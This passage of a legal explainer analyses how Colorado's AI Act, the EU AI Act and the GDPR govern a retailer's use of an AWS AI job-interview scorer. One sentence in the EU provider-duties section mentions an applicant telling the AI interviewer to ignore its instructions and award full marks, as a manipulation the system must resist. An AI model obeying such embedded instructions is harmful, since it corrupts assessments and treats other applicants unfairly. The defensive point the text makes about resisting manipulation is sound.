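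Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, but they were still not final in early December. The presumption Staney quotes is wider than the one the Chamber opposed. It applies to a score that the employer reviews "before or during the decision-making process", and apparently no longer requires the decision to agree with the score. Disagreement with the score is now one of the things an employer can use to rebut the presumption.

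In a hiring example in the adopted rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score for each. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

An employer's evidence should show that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output, had the expertise and authority to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". If the retailer gave its recruiter one eight-hour day to review all 400 transcripts, or 72 seconds each, it would struggle to rebut the presumption even if the recruiter was conscientious.

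Reading a transcript may also be weak evidence of independent analysis, since AWS's software asks the questions and writes down the answers. An applicant could argue that a recruiter who reads only the transcript has seen only the tool's output. The retailer could reply that the answers are the applicant's own words. The retailer would be safer if the recruiter had also read the application form or listened to the recording.

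AWS's statement that recruiters make the final decision gives the retailer little protection under these rules. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

### Two exclusions that do not fit Connect Talent

The Act excludes tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. Connect Talent presents information to recruiters, but it also scores candidates. A separate exclusion covers actions in which software summarises information, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

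If the retailer could switch off the scores and keep the transcripts, it would have a much better case for the exclusion. It would also have to check the agent's notes for inferences, which the August draft defined as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" that the software reaches. "The applicant worked in a shoe shop for two years" is a summary, but "The applicant gave a weak example of handling a complaint" is an opinion, and a recruiter could easily rely on it as much as on a score.

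The other exclusion covers software that converses with people in ordinary language to give them information, answer questions or generate content. The software qualifies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits using its content in them. An assistant on the retailer's website that tells applicants about shift patterns could qualify. Connect Talent's marketing is enough to disqualify it, because AWS sells it to employers for evaluating candidates. The "sole basis" clause in AWS's contract doesn't meet the policy requirement either, because it doesn't ban using the product in employment decisions.

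Some steps in the process fall outside the Act. Routine scheduling is not a consequential decision if it has no material influence on who gets the job, so the retailer does not have to explain how the system sent its invitations.

### What a rejected applicant receives

In the earlier example, the transcript changed an applicant's "I ran the returns desk" to "I ran to the returns desk." Before the retailer uses the score in its decision, it must give the applicant a clear and conspicuous notice that it uses covered software, with instructions for learning more. A prominent link in the interview invitation would be enough. The applicant doesn't have to wait ten business days, as applicants in New York do, but has no right to opt out of the software.

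The retailer then rejects the applicant. Within 30 days of making that decision, it must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. Employers that never reply to unsuccessful applicants will have to start. The letter must also set out the applicant's rights and a simple way to request more information, including:

- the tool's name and any version number
- the developer, here AWS
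- the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

The version number could be useful to a lawyer who wants to know whether two applicants faced the same software.

The Act doesn't expressly require the retailer to give its reasons. The 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required an employer to give its principal reasons in specific terms, and a reference to "internal standards or policies" would not have been enough. If a score was one of those reasons, the employer would have had to disclose it. An employer that couldn't explain how the software had influenced the decision would have been in breach.

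Under that draft, the retailer might write: "We did not select you for a second interview. Software scored your answers, and our recruiter read only the highest-scoring interviews. You scored 54 out of 100, mainly because you described no responsibility for customer returns." The applicant would see the mistake at once. If the letter mentioned only "an automated assessment", the applicant would know that software was used but would not see the mistake.

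The applicant can next request the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants, but the new Act lifts that exclusion for the right to correction. The retailer would have to change the transcript to "I ran the returns desk". It would not have to change the score of 54, which was based on the wrong transcript, because the right to correction doesn't extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

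Legislators had some reason to exclude scores, since otherwise anyone unhappy with their score could demand a better one. But when a score rests on a factual error, the applicant needs someone to reconsider the decision. The August draft addressed this by defining reconsideration as repeating the decision-making process with the corrected data.

Applicants and employers may also disagree about whether applicants can see their scores. The October draft listed scores among the personal data that an employer must produce on request. Crenshaw objected that people could use them to work out how a proprietary model operates. That risk is real for a bank's fraud detection but smaller for a shop interview, where an applicant could mainly learn from one score that they should talk more about customers.

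### Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

The applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review". Under the Act, the retailer must appoint a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider relevant, available primary evidence
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that go into it and the principal factors behind it.

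For an interview, the primary evidence is what the applicant said, so the reviewer should listen to the recording, especially when the applicant disputes the transcript. Reading the agent's stated reasons for the score would not be enough. The last requirement depends on AWS, because the retailer can't explain the principal factors behind a score unless AWS discloses them.

The right to human review applies only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The August draft would have required employers to weigh factors including the harm to the applicant, whether it was reversible, the cost of the review and the employer's size. Employers would also have had to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and gave housing as its example. Rejection for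 a seasonal shop job probably wouldn't qualify.

If 30 of the 300 rejected applicants asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the retailer would spend 15 hours on them. A company that can afford to hire 100 people for the winter would have trouble showing that this was unreasonable. If all 300 asked, the reviews would take 150 hours, almost four working weeks, and the retailer would have a stronger argument. But reading every transcript in the first place would have taken far less time than those reviews.

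One example in the August draft would have made the review much less useful. In it, a shop's software rejects a customer's application for a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the required level, but does not examine the underlying evidence. That may be adequate for a fixed credit threshold. If the retailer reviewed a hiring decision this way, it could confirm that Connect Talent had applied the fluency criterion as designed without ever asking whether a person who stacks shelves needs to be fluent. The Act's requirement to consider primary evidence weighs against such a limited review.

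The rules Weiser adopted set deadlines for these steps and, as Staney reports, forbid using AI to assist in the review. The retailer therefore can't meet a request for review by having Connect Talent score the interview again.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that the employer uses the software | Before the software influences the decision |
| Explanation of a rejection | 30 days after the decision |
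| Further information about the tool | 15 days after the request |
| Confirmation of a request for human review | 10 days after the request |
| Result of the review | 45 days after the request |

These deadlines are slow for seasonal work. If the retailer rejects someone on 10 November 2027, it can send the explanation as late as 10 December. An applicant who requests a review two days later may have to wait for the result until 26 January, when the winter jobs are over. The August draft would have suspended a rejection during the review "where possible", but a shop is unlikely to keep a Christmas job open until late January. A successful review might still help the applicant get a job the following winter.

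The Act's requirements for human review include primary evidence and a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision and doesn't default to the output. Crenshaw thinks the Act requires only the training and authority, and objects that the rules are more prescriptive. The objection is stronger against the rules' ban on AI assistance, because the Act contains no such ban.

### What AWS must give the retailer

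AWS counts as the developer if it does business in Colorado and sells a tool for use in hiring decisions there. From January 2027 it must make the following available to the retailer in an understandable form:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data AWS used to train it, as far as AWS knows them
- its known limitations, including known risks and situations where the retailer should not use it
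- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review
- any other information the retailer reasonably needs to write its notices and explanations.

AWS must also tell the retailer about material updates within a reasonable time. For example, it should tell the retailer if a new model scores hesitant speakers differently, though the Act lets AWS put the details in public release notes and notify customers directly that it has published them. AWS can protect its trade secrets, but if it withholds information the retailer needs for its notices, it must disclose that it is doing so. Both companies must keep compliance records for at least three years.

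The retailer should be able to learn from this whether the software scores the sound of a voice or only the words. The August draft would have required instructions that specify the types of data the tool uses. AWS would also have had to describe the training data in enough detail to show whether any of it was biometric.

The retailer may still get no test results. AWS must disclose the limitations it knows about, but a company that has never tested its scores for bias against older applicants may not know of any. Weiser's office asked in August whether the rules should make developers disclose their tests or say that they had done none. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* included testing among the things developers would disclose, but the draft rule did not mention it.

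Responsibility is less clear where AWS's agent conducts the interview, because the Act doesn't explicitly address tools that a vendor operates for an employer. The retailer is safest assuming that it must provide all the notices and reviews itself, since it uses the scores to choose whom to advance.

### Enforcement and liability

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notices, explanations, correction and review. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the retailer sent none of the 300 required explanations and each counted as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $6 million.

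The actual risk is much lower. Until 2030, the attorney general must first send the company a notice if a cure seems possible, and can sue only if the company hasn't cured the violation within 60 days. A company that violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this protection. The retailer could cure its failure by sending the 300 explanations late, although they would be of little use to people who had wanted work in December. According to Crenshaw, Weiser's office also wrote in October that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw complains that this promise doesn't bind the office later.

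Legislators budgeted little for enforcement. The Act gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it will need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is about two days of work a week to cover every employer, bank, landlord, insurer and school subject to the Act. New York City's experience with a complaint-driven law suggests that many violations will go unnoticed.

The Act gives applicants no new right to sue, so an applicant who never gets an explanation can complain to the attorney general but can't claim damages under it. Applicants keep their existing rights, including those under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. A complaint filed in Colorado against Intuit and HireVue relies on older laws of that kind.

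When an applicant sues for discrimination under state law, the new Act provides that a developer or a deployer "may be held liable" if covered software materially influenced the decision. The court must divide fault between them according to their relative responsibility. An applicant can cite this wording against a vendor that claims only employers can discriminate in hiring. The vendor can answer that the Act creates no new private right of action, so the applicant still needs a basis in existing law for suing the vendor.

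A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000. It finds AWS 60 per cent at fault for a grading method that penalised stutters, and the retailer 40 per cent at fault for approving fluency as a criterion. AWS would owe $60,000. If the retailer had used Connect Talent for something AWS never offered it for, such as choosing tenants for the flats above its shops, AWS would owe nothing under this provision.

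AWS also can't use its contract to pass the $60,000 to the retailer. The Act voids any clause that would make one company pay for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions, although either company can buy insurance. The retailer may still have to monitor the scores for bias, as AWS's contract requires, and neglecting this could increase its share of the fault.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

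On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the laws and attach conditions to some federal broadband money. In the order, Trump criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026.

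An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override state law, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress appears not to have passed such a moratorium since, and no court appears to have struck down any of the hiring rules in New York City, Illinois, Maryland, California or Colorado. The administration has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, but state discrimination law remains in place.

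Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit led to a suspension of enforcement. The legislature then repealed the duty of care that had drawn most of the federal criticism. The notice and explanation duties are probably easier to defend, since states have long required businesses to give customers factual information. xAI could still argue that these duties also compel speech.

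Mills and Staney treat the suspension as covering the new Act, even though xAI sued over the old one. The suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. It restrains the attorney general but doesn't postpone the retailer's duties, which begin on 1 January. It is unclear whether Weiser's successor, who takes office that month, could later seek penalties for decisions made during the suspension. A retailer that waited for the ruling would have two weeks to write its notices, get the necessary information from AWS and train somebody to review rejections.

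## The European Union: recruitment AI as high-risk, and data-protection law

Two European Union laws apply most directly to AI job interviews. The AI Act, passed in 2024, treats recruitment software as high-risk, so its makers and users will have to test, document and supervise it. This includes software that scores applicants, even if, as AWS stresses, a recruiter makes the final decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. Whether those restrictions apply depends on how the recruiter uses the scores in practice.

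Most of the AI Act's duties for recruitment software do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR already applies, as do a ban on inferring emotions at work and a duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

Suppose the retailer has been given access to the preview by AWS and is hiring for shops in Milan, and its 400 applicants all live in Italy. EU countries can keep or add rules that protect workers better than the AI Act does, so Italian law may require more of the retailer than EU law does.

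### How the Act reaches software hosted in Virginia

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as it now stands. The Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to any deployer established in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. An American retailer with no European company would therefore come under the Act if it used Connect Talent's scores to staff a shop in Milan, wherever AWS's servers were located.

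The product's languages do not bring it under the Act, and they are not evidence that AWS supplies employers in the EU. A hotel in Mexico City could interview in Spanish, a shop in São Paulo in Portuguese, and a Swiss warehouse in French, German or Italian, all outside the EU. If AWS supplied no employers in the EU, and nobody used the scores there, the Act would not apply.

Whether the Act applies is less clear when someone in Lyon interviews remotely for a job in New York. The employer uses the score in New York, so it and AWS are probably outside the Act. But the Act also lists "affected persons" in the EU among those it applies to, and the applicant is one.

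If AWS supplied Connect Talent to EU employers from the United States, it would have to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative would keep AWS's documentation for ten years and deal with the authorities. AWS could avoid this requirement by making one of Amazon's European companies the provider.

### Why a scored interview is high-risk

Article 6(2) of the AI Act makes a system high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) of that annex covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, and gives evaluating candidates as an example. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret evaluation broadly. Software counts if it "appreciably influences the decision-making process", for example by scoring an assessment, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

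One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system closely resembles Connect Talent. The system in the example evaluates applicants' written or spoken answers, gives each applicant a numerical score and generates a ranking that determines who gets an interview.

The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, which the authorities infer from its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. AWS sells Connect Talent for interviewing and scoring applicants, so its purpose is hardly in doubt. The European Commission warns that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding such uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. AWS's clause that the product shouldn't be the "sole basis" for a decision does not exclude high-risk uses.

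According to the European Commission, human involvement, such as a recruiter's part in the decision, also "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the software is for. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Angene (2026) gives employers the same warning in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

This differs from New York's audit law and California's privacy rules, which may not apply to the retailer if its recruiter reads every transcript. The European approach is easier to enforce because an authority can classify the tool without knowing how the recruiter used it. But it gives careful employers no relief, since a retailer whose recruiter spends a week reading 400 transcripts has the same duties as one whose recruiter sorts by score and stops at 100.

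### The exceptions, and why profiling rules them out

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing decisions. The provider must show that the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
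- detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

Under the Commission's draft, general background information can be preparatory, but not a specific evaluation of the case. This would rule out AWS's best argument, that a competency score only prepares for the recruiter's own assessment. A system that scores or ranks candidates also does more than a narrow procedural task.

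Even if AWS won that argument, the exceptions would not help, because the Act treats any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. An interview score fits this definition because software produces it from an applicant's answers to rate their abilities. Hiding the names on the dashboard does not change this, since the employer's applicant tracking system can still link each score to a person. AWS describes its assessments as "designed to predict candidate success", which comes very close to the definition of profiling.

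Some parts of the process could qualify for an exception on their own. The Commission exempts software that only schedules interviews, and a tool that only turned speech into text would have a good case. But AWS couldn't avoid the Act by dividing Connect Talent into agents and classifying each separately. Under the draft, agents that work together count as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision.

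The Commission would exempt software that turns a recruiter's requirements into a job description, but not software that works out the necessary qualifications itself, as Connect Talent does before the interview when it derives competencies from a job description.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act. They are also still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It appears that no final version had been published by early December. The final text could change some examples, but it is unlikely to exempt software that scores job interviews, since the Act itself names the evaluation of candidates.

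### What AWS would have to do

Providers carry most of the Act's duties. Before supplying Connect Talent as a high-risk system, AWS would need a risk management process covering both proper use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It would have to plan for customers who do not obey its contract or review all output, such as a busy recruiter who stops after the first 100 names.

AWS would also have to test the system against measures and thresholds it had set in advance. The training and test data would have to be sufficiently representative of the applicants the software would interview. For interviews in Milan, the data should include applicants from Naples and people who learned Italian as adults. AWS would have to examine the data for bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and address any it found.

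The retailer would receive instructions that state how accurate the system is, what may reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. AWS does not publish this information now. But the Act doesn't define accuracy for a job interview. AWS might report how often its scores agree with those of human graders, which would not show whether high scorers do well in the job. AWS would also have to find a way to test software that derives different competencies for each employer.

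AWS would have to design the product so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard a score and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. A dashboard that shows a low score beside an unopened transcript encourages such reliance, so AWS might have to make recruiters open the transcript before they can reject someone.

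The system must resist attempts to manipulate its output, such as an applicant telling the AI interviewer to ignore its instructions and award full marks. It must also record events automatically and meet EU accessibility requirements, which matter for applicants who are deaf or have a speech impairment.

AWS would then carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets all these requirements. Providers of recruitment software do this themselves, without an outside body. AWS would also sign a declaration, put the CE mark on the product and register it in an EU database, most of which is public. Unlike New York's law, the Act does not require anyone to publish impact ratios, but its assessment covers far more than sex, race and ethnicity, and the authorities can demand the documents behind it.

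After the launch, AWS would have to monitor how the system performs, correct or withdraw it if it broke the rules, and report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. So if AWS learned that its scores had unlawfully disadvantaged women, it would probably have to tell the authorities.

### What the retailer would have to do

The retailer would have to follow AWS's instructions for using Connect Talent. This could make the promise of human review more enforceable than it is under the contract, where the customer owes it only to AWS. If the instructions required recruiters to read every transcript, a retailer that left 300 unopened would be breaking the law, and a public authority could fine it.

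The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The retailer must make sure that any information it controls that goes into the system is relevant, so a careless job description could put it in breach. It must monitor the scores and suspend the system if it has reason to think they endanger people's rights. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

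The retailer would have to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. It would also have to tell workers' representatives and affected staff before using the software at the workplace, for instance to choose a supervisor from its shop assistants. The Act does not require applicants' consent or entitle them to a human interviewer.

Article 86 would let rejected applicants ask the retailer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspected discrimination should qualify. Unlike an employer in Colorado, the retailer would have to explain only if asked.

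In recruitment, the Act requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of how a system may affect people's rights. This duty could cover a private hospital that hired nurses through Connect Talent, but it does not cover a private retailer. The retailer will very likely need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which already applies, because the GDPR requires one when systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people leads to decisions with significant effects.

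Checking for racial bias is harder in the EU than in New York, because the GDPR tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. Since July 2026 the AI Act has let employers process such data to look for bias, but only if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must delete the data afterwards and cannot pass it to other parties, so sending an outside auditor a list of scores and ethnicities, as in New York, may be unlawful. The Act does not require the retailer to make these checks. Sex and age are not in the restricted categories, so the retailer could compare scores by either much more easily.

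The retailer should also be careful about branding, because a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. The retailer would then have all of AWS's duties, although the two companies may agree to divide the work differently. If the interviewer introduced itself as the retailer's own assistant and didn't mention AWS, an authority might ask whether the retailer had put its name on the system. Rewriting a few questions is unlikely to make the retailer a provider, because AWS designed the product so that customers could edit them.

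### The ban on inferring emotions and other rules already in force

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices, from the same month, apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees. The ban applies even if the applicant consents.

Whether the ban applies depends on which data the software uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice, and the Commission interprets the ban the same way. The retailer could not lawfully use Connect Talent if it scored enthusiasm from an applicant's pitch and pace, but the ban would not apply if it scored enthusiasm from the words in the transcript, even though the recruiter might see the same rating on the dashboard.

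The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions from features of speech. Software may detect that a candidate is whispering or has raised their voice, but may not infer from this that they are ashamed or angry. "Confidence" is a borderline case, because it could mean a feeling or a fluent way of speaking. Before the first interview, a retailer in Milan should therefore get AWS to confirm in writing whether its AI agents analyse the sound of candidates' answers.

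Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know by the first interaction at the latest that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. In AWS's Beijing demonstration, the software introduced itself as the AI interviewer, which would probably be enough. The introduction would not have to mention scoring. The retailer's own duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them starts only in December 2027.

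Providers must also mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it, which seems to cover an AI interviewer's voice. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Employers already have to support the training of staff who use AI. The original Act required them to ensure, as far as they could, that these staff had sufficient knowledge. The new version requires employers only to take measures that help staff gain that knowledge, and they do not have to guarantee what any individual recruiter knows.

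### The delay to December 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the recruitment duties by 16 months. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation took effect on 27 July, less than a week before those duties were due to start.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR applies, including its limits on automated decisions |
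| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The emotion ban and the staff-training duty start |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's rules on penalties start |
| 19 May 2026 | The Commission publishes its draft guidelines on high-risk systems |
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to disclose an AI starts; original date for the recruitment duties |
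| 2 December 2026 | Older systems must mark synthetic audio |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for recruitment systems start |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes recruitment software high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant's request for an explanation under Article 86 would probably fail today.

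The European Union gave its reasons in the regulation's preamble. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance without good reason. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the rules. Without those standards, AWS would have to guess how accurate an interview score must be, and an authority might later disagree.

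More than 110 European businesses asked for a two-year pause for similar reasons, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission had strengthened their case by missing the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. Even the draft came three and a half months late. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the draft already gave the postponed dates, although the omnibus did not become law until July.

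Digital-rights groups opposed the delay. They can point out that companies had known the original date since 2024 and that employers are using the software on people now. With the original date, the duties would have covered the retailer's hiring for Christmas 2026 and 2027. The first full Christmas season they cover will now be 2028. Supporters can answer that applicants still have some protection in the meantime from the GDPR, the ban on emotion recognition, and EU discrimination law, which prohibits indirect discrimination (the EU counterpart to disparate impact).

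The lack of standards is a convincing reason to postpone duties such as accuracy testing. It is a much weaker reason to postpone the retailer's duty to tell applicants about the system, which takes one sentence in an invitation. The EU could have postponed the technical duties and kept the original date for the applicants' rights.

The Commission first proposed to link the start date of the duties to when standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Employers can now plan for a specific date, but the duties will start then even if the standards are late again.

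### Systems that may never have to comply

A system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 can stay there without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The postponement also gave companies 16 more months to qualify for this exemption.

The exemption depends on when the provider first placed that type and model on the EU market. If AWS supplied Connect Talent to one employer in Spain in 2026, the retailer could start using the same version in Milan in 2029 and still be exempt. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so the retailer might not have to tell its applicants about the system. The Act's definition of placing a product on the market includes software supplied free of charge in the course of business, so AWS's free preview could count, but only if AWS supplied it for use in the EU.

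Cloud software changes often, which may limit the exemption. The omnibus does not define "significant changes", but the Act's original preamble equates them with substantial modifications, which are unplanned changes that affect whether a system complies or that alter its purpose. Replacing the model that grades the answers would probably qualify, so AWS might keep an older, less accurate model for longer to preserve its exemption.

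Read literally, the exemption frees older high-risk systems from the whole Act except its bans. The duty to disclose that the interviewer is an AI would therefore not apply to them. Legislators probably did not intend this, because the same article sets a date by which older systems must mark synthetic audio.

Public employers benefit less, because if a high-risk system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. A city council in Milan could therefore owe job applicants protections that a private employer there would not.

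### Fines and supervision

The Act's highest fines, for banned practices such as emotion recognition, can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties or the duty to disclose an AI can reach €15 million or 3 per cent. If the retailer had a worldwide annual turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €140 million for using software that inferred emotions and up to €60 million for failing to supervise the scores. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

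Which authority supervises AWS would depend on whose AI model Connect Talent uses. The omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive power over most systems built on a general-purpose model when the system and the model come from the same corporate group. The AI Office would therefore supervise AWS if Connect Talent ran on Amazon's own models, while a national authority would do so if it ran on another company's model. The retailer would answer to an Italian authority in either case.

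Applicants can complain to these authorities. The Act gives them no right to compensation, but they can claim it under the GDPR for financial loss or distress.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Rejection for a job is significant enough, so for the retailer the argument will be about whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing. AWS could point out that a recruiter makes the final decision.

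The Court of Justice greatly weakened that reply in December 2023. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

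The Court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that Article 22 would have a gap if only the lender's final step counted. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

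The ruling was about credit, and the Court appears not to have applied it to hiring yet. But its reasoning also fits a recruiter who sorts applicants by score and stops at 100, or who reads only the top 150 transcripts. In either case, the retailer has very probably made automated decisions about the applicants whose transcripts nobody opened.

A recruiter who marks every transcript before looking at the scores, and then rarely changes a mark, does not draw strongly on the scores. If the recruiter gives the score half the weight, it is unclear whether that counts as drawing strongly on it, since the Court set no percentage. An authority would probably compare the scores with the results, so the retailer should keep the recruiter's own marks and notes.

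European data-protection authorities expect the person reviewing an automated decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement to be little more than symbolic.

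In the SCHUFA case, SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, whereas AWS would normally process the interviews on the retailer's behalf. The retailer would then be responsible for both the score and the rejection, and could not send applicants to AWS for an answer. If AWS used the recordings to improve its product, it would probably be responsible under the GDPR for that use.

### Contract, consent and human intervention

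Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The retailer could argue that it can't staff its shops by December unless software shortens the list of applicants. The data-protection authorities accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. With 400 applications, the argument is weak, because a recruiter could read every transcript in about 33 hours.

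Consent is not a reliable basis either. It is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely, which an applicant can hardly do if refusing means losing the chance of a job. The retailer would have a better case if applicants could choose a telephone interview with a recruiter at no disadvantage. The GDPR is stricter on this point than Illinois's biometric law, which lets an employer make consent a condition of employment.

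When the retailer relies on a contract or on consent, applicants must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Colorado will offer a similar review from January 2027, but only where it is commercially reasonable, a limit the GDPR does not have.

A company that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for the retailer with €2 billion in sales would be €80 million. In the SCHUFA case, the Court described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so applicants do not have to object first.

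### How much of the score an applicant can have explained

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer asked for it.

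The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. But the company might meet this duty by explaining how far different data would have changed the result.

For the applicant whose transcript wrongly reads "I ran to the returns desk", the retailer might write, "You scored 54. An answer that described responsibility for customer returns would have scored about 68." The applicant could see at once that the transcript was wrong, and would learn much less from a general list of competencies. To write this explanation, the retailer would need AWS to rescore the answer with the correct words.

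AWS might object that this reveals trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically rule out disclosure whenever a trade secret is involved. The retailer therefore needs a contract that lets it get the information from AWS in order to submit it.

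This right to an explanation applies only if there was an automated decision. If the recruiter had read every transcript carefully, the retailer might not have to explain the scoring. Applicants could still ask for a copy of their personal data, which should include the score and the agent's notes. In 2017 the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper are the candidate's personal data.

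### The proposal to relax Article 22

The AI omnibus did not amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate omnibus for data law that would rewrite Article 22. That proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so the current wording still applies.

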